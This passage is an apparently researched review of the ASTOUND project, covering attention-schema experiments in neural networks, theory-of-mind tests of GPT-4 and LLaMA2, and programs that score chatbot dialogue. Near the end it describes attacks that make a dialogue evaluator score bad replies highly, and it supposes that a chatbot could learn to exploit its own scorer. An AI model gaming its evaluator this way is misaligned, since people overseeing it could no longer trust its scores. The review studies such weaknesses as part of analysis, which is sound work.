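# The ASTOUND project: its publications, its prototypes and what they showed

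## What ASTOUND promised and what counts as its output

ASTOUND was a European research project that aimed to give a chatbot a form of "artificial consciousness" and to show that this made it more socially competent. It drew on the attention schema theory of Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist who explains awareness as the brain's simplified model of its own attention. The project began on 1 December 2022. The European Innovation Council, which funds early and risky technology for the EU, contributed about 3.3 million euros.

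The European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges* lists ASTOUND as a 36-month project, which puts its planned end in November 2025. The actual closing date does not seem to be public, but Luis Fernando D'Haro, one of ASTOUND's researchers in Madrid, called the project "recently completed" in Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Expression of Interest*, a call for postdoctoral applicants with an April 2026 deadline.

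The money came through a one-off call, "Awareness Inside", which the council opened in June 2021. The council challenged researchers to define awareness and achieve it in machines, partly because it hoped people would trust robots and decision aids that appear aware. Eight projects won funding, and *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) introduces each of them. The projects range from swarms of soft robots to air traffic management for drones, and their ideas of awareness differ accordingly. ASTOUND's definition is therefore its own, not one set by the call.

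Four organisations and Graziano shared the work. The partners describe their tasks in CORDIS's *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, the project's first periodic report on the European Commission's database of funded research:

- Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM) brought modules for conversational systems and programs that score dialogue, as well as methods for classifying human movement from sensors.
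- Indeep AI, a Spanish company, worked with Graziano on turning the theory into a component for modern language models.
- University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf (UKE) was to measure how chatting with a "conscious" chatbot affects people, compared with chatting with one that lacks consciousness.
- École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris was to look for biases that a chatbot inherits from its training data, and for ways to remove them.

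Indeep AI was the coordinator when the council selected the project, but the website DeepSync lists UPM as the coordinator. The company's side of the work also appears under two names. ASTOUND's *PARTNERS* lists Guido Manzi, whose team proposed the first architecture, under Alien Technology Transfer, but he appears under Indeep AI elsewhere.

### Attention, and a model of attention

When two friends talk in a busy café, the listener's brain processes the friend's voice in depth and does much less with the other sounds, such as clattering cups, music and a good story at the next table. Neuroscientists call this selective use of limited processing capacity "attention".

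In Graziano's theory, the brain also keeps a rough running description of what its attention is doing, something like "I am taken up with what she is telling me". This description, the attention schema, leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals. Graziano proposes that people draw on it when they report being aware of something. It also helps the brain control attention, since a controller generally does better with a model of the thing it controls. For example, the listener can notice that the story at the next table is starting to distract them, and turn back to the friend.

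The same kind of model also applies to other people. If the friend's eyes drift to the door, the listener takes her to be aware of whoever has just come in, expects her to miss the next sentence, and waits. This use of the model connects the theory of awareness to ASTOUND's promise about manners in conversation.

Chatbots already have something called attention, though the word means less there. Nearly all run on transformers, a type of neural network. Suppose the friend's words reach such a network as text: "My sister rang the landlord, and she was furious." To process "she", the network compares a list of numbers for that word with a list for each word it can draw on. It converts the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, then mixes information from those words in proportion to their weights. "Sister" should get a large weight. The network repeats this many times in each layer.

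In the café's terms, the weights correspond to attention itself. A standard transformer has no separate component that describes where the weights are going or predicts where they will go next. ASTOUND proposed to add one. Its official objective, published in CORDIS's *A new way to bring consciousness to AI*, was an architecture that would join the attention layers of a deep network to a long-term memory and an attention schema. The schema would determine "empathic and trustworthy decision-making". Some earlier evidence made this look promising. According to ASTOUND's website, Graziano's team had found that a small network tracked a moving target much better with a simple attention schema. After the project ended, D'Haro still described attention in transformers as "largely implicit" and proposed making it explicit as new research.

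### What the project meant by artificial consciousness

Della Santina and colleagues, including D'Haro, Manzi and researchers from the Hamburg and Paris partners, first define ASTOUND's artificial consciousness as the quality of a conversational system that can hold a coherent discussion suited to its context, regulate itself, and keep up both short and long interactions with people. They then relate it to the agent's ability to predict where its own attention, and that of others, will go next. To make this prediction, the agent needs a representation of the act of attending, which also lets it report on that act, for instance in words. The project used "awareness" as mostly interchangeable with "artificial consciousness".

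Neither part of ASTOUND's definition mentions subjective experience, such as how coffee tastes or pain feels. Most of the wider debate about conscious machines is about this kind of experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes it as its subject, treats the attention schema theory as one of many rival accounts, and notes that there is no consensus on how to attribute consciousness even to animals. A chatbot could meet ASTOUND's definition in full without advancing that debate.

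The project's publicity blurs the difference. On its website, the project promises "to establish consciousness in machines" and describes a machine that would attribute consciousness to itself and to the people it talks to. The same passage in the periodic report uses the phrase "a kind of artificial consciousness" instead, which is closer to what the project could hope to deliver.

If artificial consciousness is defined as the ability to hold a coherent, well-adapted conversation, there is also no way to test whether it improves coherence and adaptation, because the claim is true by definition. The hypothesis therefore has to be about the second part of the definition, the model of attention, which is the only part engineers can add to a chatbot and remove.

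### The hypothesis and the test it calls for

The partners stated their hypothesis in two versions. The first is that artificial consciousness based on the theory "will unambiguously improve" the choice of a suitable language register, adaptation to the interlocutor, and coherence over a long conversation. The second is that an attention schema will unambiguously improve a virtual agent's performance in "a task of natural language understanding". The official objective is the second version without the word "unambiguously".

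Researchers can score language understanding on a benchmark with right and wrong answers. The other three outcomes are social. Suppose a nine-year-old and a retired art historian each ask a museum guide about the same painting. Register is how difficult and formal the guide's wording is. Adaptation means taking account of what each visitor knows and wants. Long-term coherence means that half an hour later the guide does not contradict itself or forget that the child is afraid of the dark paintings. A system might well improve on a comprehension test without getting better at any of these three.

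The word "improve" implies a comparison, most obviously between two chatbots with the same underlying model, training data and instructions, only one of which has an attention schema. People who do not know which chatbot is which would hold long conversations with each and rate the three behaviours, or researchers would score the transcripts with a program whose scores are known to correlate with human ratings.

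Two details of the planned architecture complicate this comparison. The design included a long-term memory as well as the schema, and a memory alone would very likely make a chatbot more coherent over a long conversation, so the chatbot without the schema must keep the memory. A schema also adds parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and larger networks often do better simply because they are larger. A fair control would therefore have an extra component of similar size that does not model attention. It would also help to check that the component called a schema actually predicts attention in the finished chatbot.

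The partners had something close to this in mind. UKE's task was to compare the effects of a conscious chatbot with those of a chatbot without consciousness, which is a with-and-without comparison if the two systems differ in nothing else. Testing a good chatbot on its own could not settle the matter. Neither could showing that a schema helps a network with some task other than conversation, although that would make the hypothesis more plausible.

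### The first year, and the end of the public reporting

Work on the architecture started quickly. *ASTOUND LOGO*, a post D'Haro wrote for the project's blog (luisfernandodharo, 2023), describes a meeting on 18 January 2023 at which Manzi's team presented a proposal and Graziano commented on how it fitted his theory. The periodic report covers the first of the project's three years, to the end of November 2023. By then Indeep AI and Graziano had proposed a way to implement the theory's schema in transformers and had run several experiments on it. The partners called the results "promising", but wrote that the mechanism still needed improvement, tests on more complex problems, and a demonstration that it was useful in conversational systems.

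The other partners had not tested the hypothesis either. UPM had created a dataset of dialogues about works of art for training the chatbot. To prepare for a new consciousness test, which the partners named the "Turing-Graziano test", UKE was testing existing language models and many people on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The report contains only plans for ENS and no first-year results, although the blog shows ENS philosopher Aïda Elamrani setting up an ethics advisory board in the first months.

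OpenAI released ChatGPT the day before ASTOUND started. In the report, the partners wrote that such models had created a new paradigm, which they were trying to use for problems such as commonsense and ethical alignment. The new models also made the partners' own task harder, because an attention schema has less room to unambiguously improve a chatbot that already holds long, well-adapted conversations.

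No second periodic report or final report on ASTOUND has turned up, and a copy of the CORDIS page from October 2025 still had only the first periodic report. A sister project from the same call has a second report, covering the period up to March 2025, in CORDIS's *Counterfactual Assessment and Valuation for Awareness Architecture*. CORDIS's *Aware Systems for Smart Interactive muSeums and arT* reports on ASSIST, a five-month spin-off in 2025, but it concerns a museum guide and its market.

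The main source for the last two years is a short success story from the European Innovation Council. Its timeline lists the architecture as "designed" in January 2024, followed by a turn to applications in May 2024 and then two prototypes, a document assistant and a museum guide. The story describes the project's agents as having "genuine social competence" but gives no measurement of it. On CORDIS, the objective of a follow-on project lists the parts ASTOUND handed over for analysing documents. The list includes a theory-of-mind module but not an attention schema.

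### The publication list

With so little reporting, most of the evidence has to come from the project's papers. The June 2026 copy of the publication list in CORDIS's *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness* has 50 entries. Going by their titles, they fall roughly into these groups, though a few could sit in more than one:

| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Dialogue systems and ways of evaluating them | 13 |
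| Emotion in speech, other audio work, social perception | 8 |
| Art and museums | 7 |
| Ethics, law, bias and philosophy | 6 |
| Sign language and hand poses | 5 |
| Smell, and how memorable videos are | 4 |
| Detecting Parkinson's disease from movement sensors | 3 |
| Awareness, theory of mind and attention schemas | 3 |
| Answering questions about images | 1 |

Only one title contains the words "attention schema": *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, from 2023.

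About a quarter of the entries have no visible connection with chatbots, though some of these relate to the project's plans. The partners meant to use movement sensors to understand how people interact with the chatbot, and they wanted the system to be accessible to deaf users, so work on sign language fits. Detecting Parkinson's disease is harder to connect to the project. Probably the simplest explanation is that UPM's speech technology group, which works on health sensors and sign language according to D'Haro's call, reported papers from its existing research under the grant.

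A paper's place on the list shows only that someone reported a link between it and the grant. The paper may not test the hypothesis or even have come out of the project. For example, the list includes *PoE*, a program for scoring chatbot replies. The partners released it in December 2022, the month the project began, so most of the work on it must have been done earlier.

The list is neither complete nor final. The CORDIS copy had 47 entries in January 2026 and has since gained three, all on ethics, law or philosophy. The list includes the theory-of-mind study only as a preprint, although *Nature Human Behaviour* published a version in 2024.

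The section for deliverables, the documents and other results that a project owes its funder, is blank in both copies. However, in a March 2023 post, luisfernandodharo mentions reminders to the partners about the next deliverables due.

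## Attention schemas built into neural networks

ASTOUND's hypothesis is about what an attention schema adds to a chatbot, so the most relevant experiments compare neural networks with and without one. Three papers make this comparison. Some are more closely connected with the project than others, and only one is on its publication list.

All three build on work from Graziano's laboratory. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to catch a falling ball that it could see clearly only inside a movable "spotlight". A second display showed the network where the spotlight was. The network learned the game with this display but struggled to learn without it, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers switched the display off after training.

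In that experiment, the researchers supplied a ready-made schema. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, instead gave a network spare capacity with no assigned use. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, report that a representation of attention emerged when tracking attention helped control it, and that this representation did not have to be a perfect copy.

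### Predicting and editing attention in cooperative games

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues applied the idea to transformer-style attention and to teams of agents. These agents are programs that see part of a game world, choose moves and learn from rewards. Each agent divides its view into patches, scores them, and combines their information according to the scores. A policy network then uses the result to pick a move.

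The schema is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each time step to the next. It predicts the final mixture that attention will produce, and training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual mixtures. It also produces a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the attention scores, so any patch with a zero is excluded.

Liu and colleagues compared this design with attention alone and with three arrangements that placed the recurrent network before, after or beside attention. They also tested four variants of the schema. One had no mask, one applied the mask to the choice of move instead of the scores, one applied it to the output of attention instead, and one sent the policy network the predicted mixture in place of the real one.

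In the main game, GhostRun, agents lose points for every step and for every ghost that any teammate can see. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a maze of 13 by 13 squares and share the reward. The schema did best in GhostRun across ten random starting points, in both the familiar setting and an altered one. The version that masks the scores also did best in MazeCleaners. However, the paper shows the rewards only in plots and describes the schema's lead over the other main designs as "marginal advantages".

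The version without a mask was not among the best, which suggests that editing attention matters. No version kept the mask and dropped the prediction, so it is unclear whether prediction contributes anything or whether removing distracting patches might be enough. Liu and colleagues also did not establish whether the schema represents the attention of teammates, so teamwork could have improved simply because each agent handled its own view better.

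This is the paper on ASTOUND's list, but it looks like outside work because its funders are Canadian and Liu and colleagues thank the ASTOUND team only for "stimulating discussions". In *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, Elamrani (2025), who worked on ASTOUND in Paris, describes the project as carrying this approach forward.

### Reading another network's attention

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted Liu's design to test whether a schema helps one network understand another. Graziano links the paper to ASTOUND, but it is not on the project's list of publications. AE Studios and the US National Institute of Mental Health funded the work.

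The researchers first trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. For networks with a schema, sorting pictures made up 95% of the training objective and predicting their own attention made up 5%. Each network then became a sender or a receiver. As the senders sorted more pictures, the researchers saved each sender's attention scores and made a scrambled copy of each set. Receivers got these scores in place of a picture and had to classify them as genuine or scrambled. Only the final block of a receiver could still learn, so the rest kept what it had learned from sorting pictures and, if the receiver had a schema, from predicting its own attention.

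Guessing would give 50%. Each accuracy below is an average of 27 measurements:

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

An attention schema in the sender raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points. One in the receiver added 10 points if the sender also had one, but less than 2 if the sender did not. This fits poorly with ASTOUND's aim of building a chatbot that understands people better. Such a chatbot would be in the receiver's position, and the receiver gained little unless the sender had the same artificial component.

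Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself also becomes simpler, and so easier for others to read. They cite experiments by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks became more regular when trained to predict their own internal activity.

The mask is a simpler possible explanation. Farrell and colleagues saved the scores from senders with a schema after the mask had set some of them to zero, but saved unmasked scores from the other senders. A regular arrangement of zeros may be easy to tell from a scrambled one, whether or not the network can predict itself. They did not train a network with a mask but no prediction task, which would have separated the two explanations.

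The researchers tested whether the schema helps simply by making the network more complex. It made no significant difference to sorting pictures (p = 0.73, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the schema had no effect) or to learning a second picture task (p = 0.46). This supports their view that the benefit is specific to judging attention. But they estimated that the tests had only a 6% and an 11% chance of detecting effects as small as those observed, so the tests could have missed a modest general benefit.

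The last experiment was a joint task. Two networks coloured the same picture over many turns, without knowing which pixels the partner would choose in the current turn. Both received the same reward:

reward = (0.5 × new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

If the pair colours ten new pixels without overlap, the reward is 5. If two pixels overlap, the reward for the same ten drops to 5 / 4.4, or about 1.14, so it helps to anticipate the partner.

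Teams in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed teams 1.91, and teams without a schema 1.76. Overlap was about 6% lower in teams with two schemas than in teams with none (54.51 versus 57.79 pixels per image). In mixed teams, the network with the schema learned to colour few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema made the network more predictable. That may be right, but the partner could also have avoided overlap more easily because the network with the schema coloured so few pixels.

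### ASAC: a schema inside the transformer

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a module for transformers that is the closest match to ASTOUND's plan. Its link to the project is an inference, because the paper is not on the list and names no funder. However, Manzi is an author, and he and two co-authors, including Dianbo Liu of the 2023 paper, use email addresses that appear to belong to Alien Technology Transfer, which ASTOUND names as part of its consortium. The module also fits the transformer work in the project's first periodic report.

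ASAC works on the raw attention scores, before the transformer turns them into weights. Take the earlier sentence, "My sister rang the landlord, and she was furious", and suppose that "she" has scores of 2.0 for "sister", 1.5 for "landlord" and 0.5 for "rang". An ordinary transformer would convert these into weights of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. With invented numbers, ASAC does this instead:

1. An encoder, a small network with two layers, compresses the scores into a short code, say (0.9, 0.2).
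2. The module looks for the nearest entry in its codebook, a limited list of codes learned in training. The entry (1, 0) is 0.22 away and (0, 1) is 1.20 away, so it picks (1, 0).
3. A decoder expands that entry into three rebuilt scores: 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3.
4. The module adds these to the original scores, which gives 4.2, 2.5 and 0.8. The weights become about 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03.

In this example, "she" now draws much more heavily on "sister". Part of that increase is automatic, because even a perfect copy would double every score, which sharpens attention without changing which word scores highest.

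Training minimises a combined loss:

total loss = task loss + 0.01 × (reconstruction loss + codebook loss)

The task loss penalises wrong answers. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the rebuilt and original scores, here 0.11. The codebook loss penalises the squared distance between the encoder's code and the chosen entry. It counts this distance twice, once to move the entry and once to move the encoder, and comes to 0.10 here. The reconstruction and codebook losses together add only 0.0021 to the total. If the network gave the right answer a probability of 70%, the task loss would be about 0.36, so training would push the network almost entirely towards getting the answer right.

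#### Results on images

Saxena and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with and without ASAC, widening the ones without it so that both had almost the same number of parameters. The transformers with ASAC learned faster and classified more accurately across the standard image datasets. The near-equal sizes largely rule out extra parameters as the explanation.

They also trained single networks to do several tasks, with a label telling the network which task to do. The ordinary transformer received the label with its input. ASAC received it with the input, in the decoder or in both places (accuracy in %):

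| Tasks | Ordinary | ASAC, input | ASAC, decoder | ASAC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles: equal sides? mostly in the upper half? | 78.66 | 96.71 | 96.01 | 94.39 |
| Sort-of-CLEVR: questions about shapes | 63.15 | 67.08 | 73.23 | 71.09 |
| MNIST digits: odd or even? prime or not? | 96.78 | 97.17 | 97.04 | 97.35 |
| CIFAR10 and SVHN: objects, house numbers | 85.94 | 86.58 | 84.25 | 86.56 |
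| ODIR-5K: eight labels for eye photographs | 83.44 | 83.46 | 75.60 | 79.32 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns of figures, because the label is in the same place in both. ASAC is ahead in all five rows, by a very large margin on Triangles but by less than one point in three of the others. On the eye photographs, putting the label only in the decoder lowers the result by nearly 8 points.

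Results on deliberately altered images were also mixed. ASAC did worse than the ordinary transformer on CIFAR10 at every strength of the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), an attack that changes pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. But it did better on all four datasets against an attack that repeats such changes in small steps.

#### Results on language

The language experiment comes closest to the version of ASTOUND's hypothesis that predicts better "natural language understanding". Saxena and colleagues added ASAC to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, then trained the model further on tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding.

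The largest gain was on RTE, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. Accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.624, or about ten more correct answers out of 277. On STSB, the task of rating how similar two sentences are, the difference was negligible (p = 0.58). For a third task, SST2, the paper reports p = 0.0001, but its own averages and spreads imply roughly 0.2. The same check supports the RTE gain.

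The comparison may still be unfair. Saxena and colleagues reset the ordinary model's last layer to random values, but write that the ASAC model kept its pretrained weights in all layers. If this is literally true, the ordinary model had to relearn a whole layer while the ASAC model had to learn only the new module. This should matter most when there is little training data. RTE has the least, about 2,500 examples, and shows the largest gain, while a task with 364,000 examples shows almost none. But scores on STSB and another small task barely changed, so the difference in starting weights cannot fully explain the results.

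The wording could also mean that the researchers reset both last layers. The paper's settings do not clear this up, because they list codebook sizes even for the ordinary model, which should have no codebook. A convincing test would treat both last layers alike and match the number of parameters, as the image experiments did. Without such a test, the RTE result is weak evidence for the schema.

### Is a compressed copy of attention a schema?

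Saxena and colleagues call the codebook entries "attention schemas". Whether the entries qualify depends on the definition. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attention schema as an internal model that a system uses to represent and control how it distributes its attention. In the 2026 position paper *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues also want a schema to capture how priorities change over time and how those priorities will affect later processing.

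ASAC can reasonably be said to have an attention schema under the looser definition, because it represents the pattern of attention scores and then changes those scores. The representation is compressed, but that doesn't disqualify it, since Graziano's schema is also a simplification.

The decoder falls short of the stricter standard on prediction. It rebuilds scores that the network has just calculated, and the loss does not reward it for anticipating the next ones, although Saxena and colleagues say that it predicts. Liu's schema comes closer, because it has a memory and must infer what attention will look like after editing, but Liu and colleagues concede that it is "far from being a rich, coherent, descriptive, and predictive model of attention". Graziano has not always insisted on prediction either, since the display in the 2021 ball game showed only where the spotlight was and had been.

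A more serious doubt is that the network may not use the codes as information about its attention at all. ASAC may just be a regulariser, which pushes a network towards simpler patterns that carry over better to new data. Compressing the scores into a short list of codes could do this even if the network never used the codes as a description of its attention. Saxena and colleagues themselves credit the compression with making the model more tolerant of noise.

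The researchers looked for evidence in how the network used its codebook. The network used different codes for everyday objects and house numbers (p = 0.0052), and its codes did not differ significantly between the eight eye tasks. The researchers interpret this as sensible sharing of resources between similar tasks. But photographs of everyday objects look very different from photographs of house numbers, so the difference in codes may only reflect the pictures.

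*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses better controls in its experiments on a different kind of self-model. Its comparison agents help separate the benefit of the self-model from the benefit of any narrow channel. An equivalent control for ASAC would apply the same codebook to something other than attention. If accuracy rose just as much, modelling attention would not be the reason for the gain.

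The regulariser explanation would also account for why ASAC improves image classification and Farrell's schema does not. If a model of attention were enough, both should help, but if the gain comes from compression, only ASAC should, because Farrell's schema has no codebook. The difference could also arise because ASAC sits in every layer of the image networks and can strengthen scores as well as weaken them, while Farrell's schema sits after a single block and can only switch scores off. Farrell's picture tasks also had just two categories, which may have left less room for improvement. Nobody has run both designs on the same images, but for now the regulariser explanation seems more likely.

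Recent writing does not always reflect these uncertainties. Normandale and colleagues state that implementing the theory in neural networks has "consistently resulted in improvements in cooperative tasks", but their citations include the 2021 ball game, which had a single player. Thorat and Chopra more carefully treat such models as a way to find out what a schema must contain and when it is useful. They warn that support for one step of a theory does not carry over to the next, and by that standard better control of attention is not yet evidence of better social skills.

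### From classification to conversation

None of the three papers tested a model in conversation. Liu and colleagues say they did not explore language, and Farrell and colleagues worked with pictures, attention scores and coloured pixels. ASAC processed text, but only to classify or score sentences and sentence pairs, not to write replies. Saxena and colleagues leave large language models to future work, although their paper appeared 20 months after the date the European Innovation Council gives for the design of the project's architecture.

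## Measuring theory of mind, dialogue quality and consciousness

ASTOUND needed a way to test whether an attention schema improves a chatbot. Its researchers developed or planned measures of whether a model can infer what people think and feel, whether its replies are good, and whether it is conscious.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a museum visitor tells a chatbot, "My husband copied this painting for years. He never got the blue right, and now he never will." If a test asked what she meant, the chatbot might correctly answer that her husband has died and that she misses him. In conversation, the same chatbot might reply to her with a paragraph on the price of blue pigment. A much simpler program that answers anything sad with "I'm sorry. Would you like to tell me more?" would give the better reply without inferring that anyone had died. Neither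 reply would show whether the program that gave it is conscious in ASTOUND's sense of having a model of its own attention.

### Theory of mind in the models of 2023

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five written tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta. Graziano, Manzi and researchers from the Hamburg partner co-wrote the study. A post on the project's blog, *Testing theory of mind in Large Language models and humans* (fjmirandav, 2024), calls the study "central to the ASTOUND project".

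Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. About 50 people took each test, or 250 in all, and follow-up experiments brought the number of human participants to 1,907. The table compares each model with people using effect sizes, where 0 means no difference and larger values mean a clearer difference.

| Test | What the reader must work out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
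| False belief | Where someone will look for an object that another person moved in their absence | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Whether a speaker means the opposite of the words | Better (0.32) | Worse (0.64) | Worse (0.70) |
| Hinting | What a speaker is indirectly asking for | Better (0.32) | No clear difference | Worse (0.57) |
| Strange stories | Why a character says something that is not literally true | Better (0.60) | No clear difference | Worse (0.41) |
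| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | Worse (0.55) | Worse (0.72) | Better (0.44) |

The models could have memorised the published tests, so the researchers wrote new items for every test except the irony test, which was not publicly available. GPT-4 and LLaMA2 did no worse on the new items. Strachan and colleagues warn that this check is weaker for the false belief and faux pas tests, because the items within each test have the same structure and a model could learn a shortcut.

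Small changes to the false belief stories, such as making the containers transparent, caused the GPT models to make mistakes. But 757 people who were given the altered stories also failed on half of the changes, so the models' mistakes alone don't show that the models lack an ability people have.

#### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test and LLaMA2 passed

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The reader must say whether anyone said something they should not have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Another question checks basic comprehension. The researchers scored only the question about Lisa's knowledge, and the correct answer is "no".

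GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but answered that the story left it unclear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. That is literally true, but people answer "no" because a friend is unlikely to insult new curtains on purpose.

GPT-4 might have been unable to make that inference, considered both possibilities without ranking them, or identified the likelier one without committing to it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which suggests that it had made the inference but not committed to an answer. GPT-3.5 also improved but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of items.

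However, the correct answer was still always that the speaker did not know, so a model that assumed ignorance every time would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Amanda goes to a school reunion and meets Michael, who used to be an awkward boy who wrote poetry. In one ending, she tells him she hopes the awkward poet from her class isn't coming, which suggests that she hasn't recognised him. In another, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she has. In the third, she asks him where the bar is, which gives no clue either way.

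GPT-4's answers shifted with the endings in the same direction as people's. It gave the most unsure answers when there was no clue (42 of 90, against 6 for the faux pas and 17 when the speaker seemed to know). LLaMA2 was more likely to answer "didn't know" after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge (p = 0.18). It also reported an offensive remark in every story, even when there was none.

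LLaMA2's success on the original test therefore probably came from a bias towards attributing ignorance, though the data favour "no difference" between those two endings by less than two to one. Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's cautious answers may come from training meant to stop it from making things up, but the experiments can't confirm this because they varied the questions and not the training.

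The study seems to have improved in peer review. On 6 October 2023, the editor at Nature Human Behaviour wrote that three referees had "quite substantial concerns" about the manuscript, whose title then mentioned only GPT models (*Peer Review Information*). The researchers collected the LLaMA2 data and the answers to the three-ending stories in October and November. The preprint on ASTOUND's publication list has the older title and probably lacks both sets of data.

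All three models were off the shelf, with no attention schema added, so the study cannot show whether a schema improves theory of mind. Researchers could use its tests and human scores to compare a model with and without a schema. But GPT-4 already matched or beat people on four of the five tests, which would leave little room for a schema to raise its scores.

#### Newer models and objections to the tests

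Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so these scores should not be read as current limits. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude* covers newer model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and reviews the evidence on a related skill, emotional intelligence. In one study it describes, six models averaged 81% on five tests of this skill, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the people and models may not have taken them under the same conditions.

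It remains unclear what the tests measure, even when models score highly. Bujka, Lukács and colleagues (2025), who used the Strange Stories to test the language models of their time, ask whether models that learn from text, without a body or a social life, can attribute mental states as robustly as people do. Strachan and colleagues raise a related problem with false belief stories, which people find hard because they must set aside what they know. A model with no viewpoint of its own would not face that difficulty, so the same score may reflect a different ability.

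Another problem for ASTOUND is that these tests concern characters in a short story. A chatbot has to work out what the person it is talking to believes, update that as the conversation goes on, and use it in its replies. Strachan and colleagues leave such live interaction to future work.

### Programs that score conversation

Dialogue quality is harder to score than a test of theory of mind because almost any remark has many good replies. People can handle this but are expensive, so UPM and its collaborators worked on dialogue evaluators, programs that score replies in place of human judges. Researchers usually test an evaluator by measuring how well its scores correlate with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, and this field treats anything above 0.8 as strong.

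#### The Panel of Experts

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *PoE*, describe the Panel of Experts, which scores how appropriate a single reply is to the lines just before it. It works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model reads the recent conversation and the reply together.
2. Five small add-on networks, the "experts", adjust this reading. Each specialises in one kind of conversation: everyday chat, emotional situations, personal interests, exchanges of knowledge, or discussions on Reddit.
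3. Each expert estimates the probability that the reply is appropriate.
4. If the conversation is of a familiar kind, the program uses the matching expert. Otherwise it takes the average, so estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.7.

The researchers trained the panel on two million pairs of contexts and replies. They took good replies from real conversations, paraphrased some of them, and had chatbots write more. To make bad replies, they dropped or shuffled words, changed details, or used a reply from another conversation. An existing evaluator then labelled the pairs, and the researchers discarded those it labelled with less than 90% confidence.

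On five datasets of unfamiliar kinds of conversation, the panel's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with human ratings. A single network trained on the same data reached 0.40, so the panel helped only a little. The panel's correlations varied widely across the datasets, from 0.28 to 0.67. The highest was for a dataset of randomly sampled replies, which are probably easier to judge than those of a competent chatbot. Without that dataset, the average is 0.37.

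An evaluator this imprecise could still rank two chatbots correctly over thousands of replies if its errors were random. It would be less useful if it consistently favoured a certain style, because an attention schema might change the style of replies as well as their quality.

#### Other languages and language models as judges

Two later studies acknowledge funding from ASTOUND and other grants. For the first, *xDial-Eval* (2023), Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues machine-translated 14,930 rated replies and 8,691 rated conversations from English into nine other languages. They then tested how well evaluators judged the relevance of replies and the coherence of whole conversations. The best results came from combining a language model fine-tuned for the task with an older evaluator. These combinations reached 0.489 for replies, with the Panel of Experts as the older evaluator, and 0.422 for conversations.

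In one of their examples of "incoherent" dialogue, a person mentions that their dog was sick on the carpet. The chatbot asks whether they cleaned it up, the person says yes, and the chatbot asks again.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) compared 30 language models as judges of dialogue, and added GPT-4 for the data with human ratings. GPT-4's scores correlated best with those ratings, averaging 0.564 for replies and 0.669 for conversations. The researchers also deliberately damaged good replies and conversations to see whether the scores would fall. No model they tested this way caught every kind of damage. When they replaced a reply with a random one, the best model lowered the relevance score by the required amount in only 62% of cases.

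ChatGPT lowered its score for how engaging a conversation was in only 7.5% of conversations where a speaker contradicted themselves. This doesn't establish how well it can measure coherence, because it may have detected some contradictions without rating the conversation as less engaging. The judges also date from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

#### Fooling the evaluators

In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 evaluators against deliberate attacks. A language model repeatedly rewrote replies to find versions on which an evaluator disagreed with a stronger model, which stood in for human judges. The attacks made one of the evaluators, Panel of Experts, score bad replies well in at least 95% of attempts on each of four dialogue datasets.

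The Panel of Experts may still be useful for comparing ordinary chatbots, which do not search for such weaknesses. But ASTOUND's partners wanted their chatbot to learn from its mistakes through self-assessment, and they described the panel as a metric for that purpose. A chatbot that learned to raise its own score could exploit the evaluator much as the attack did.

#### The public challenges

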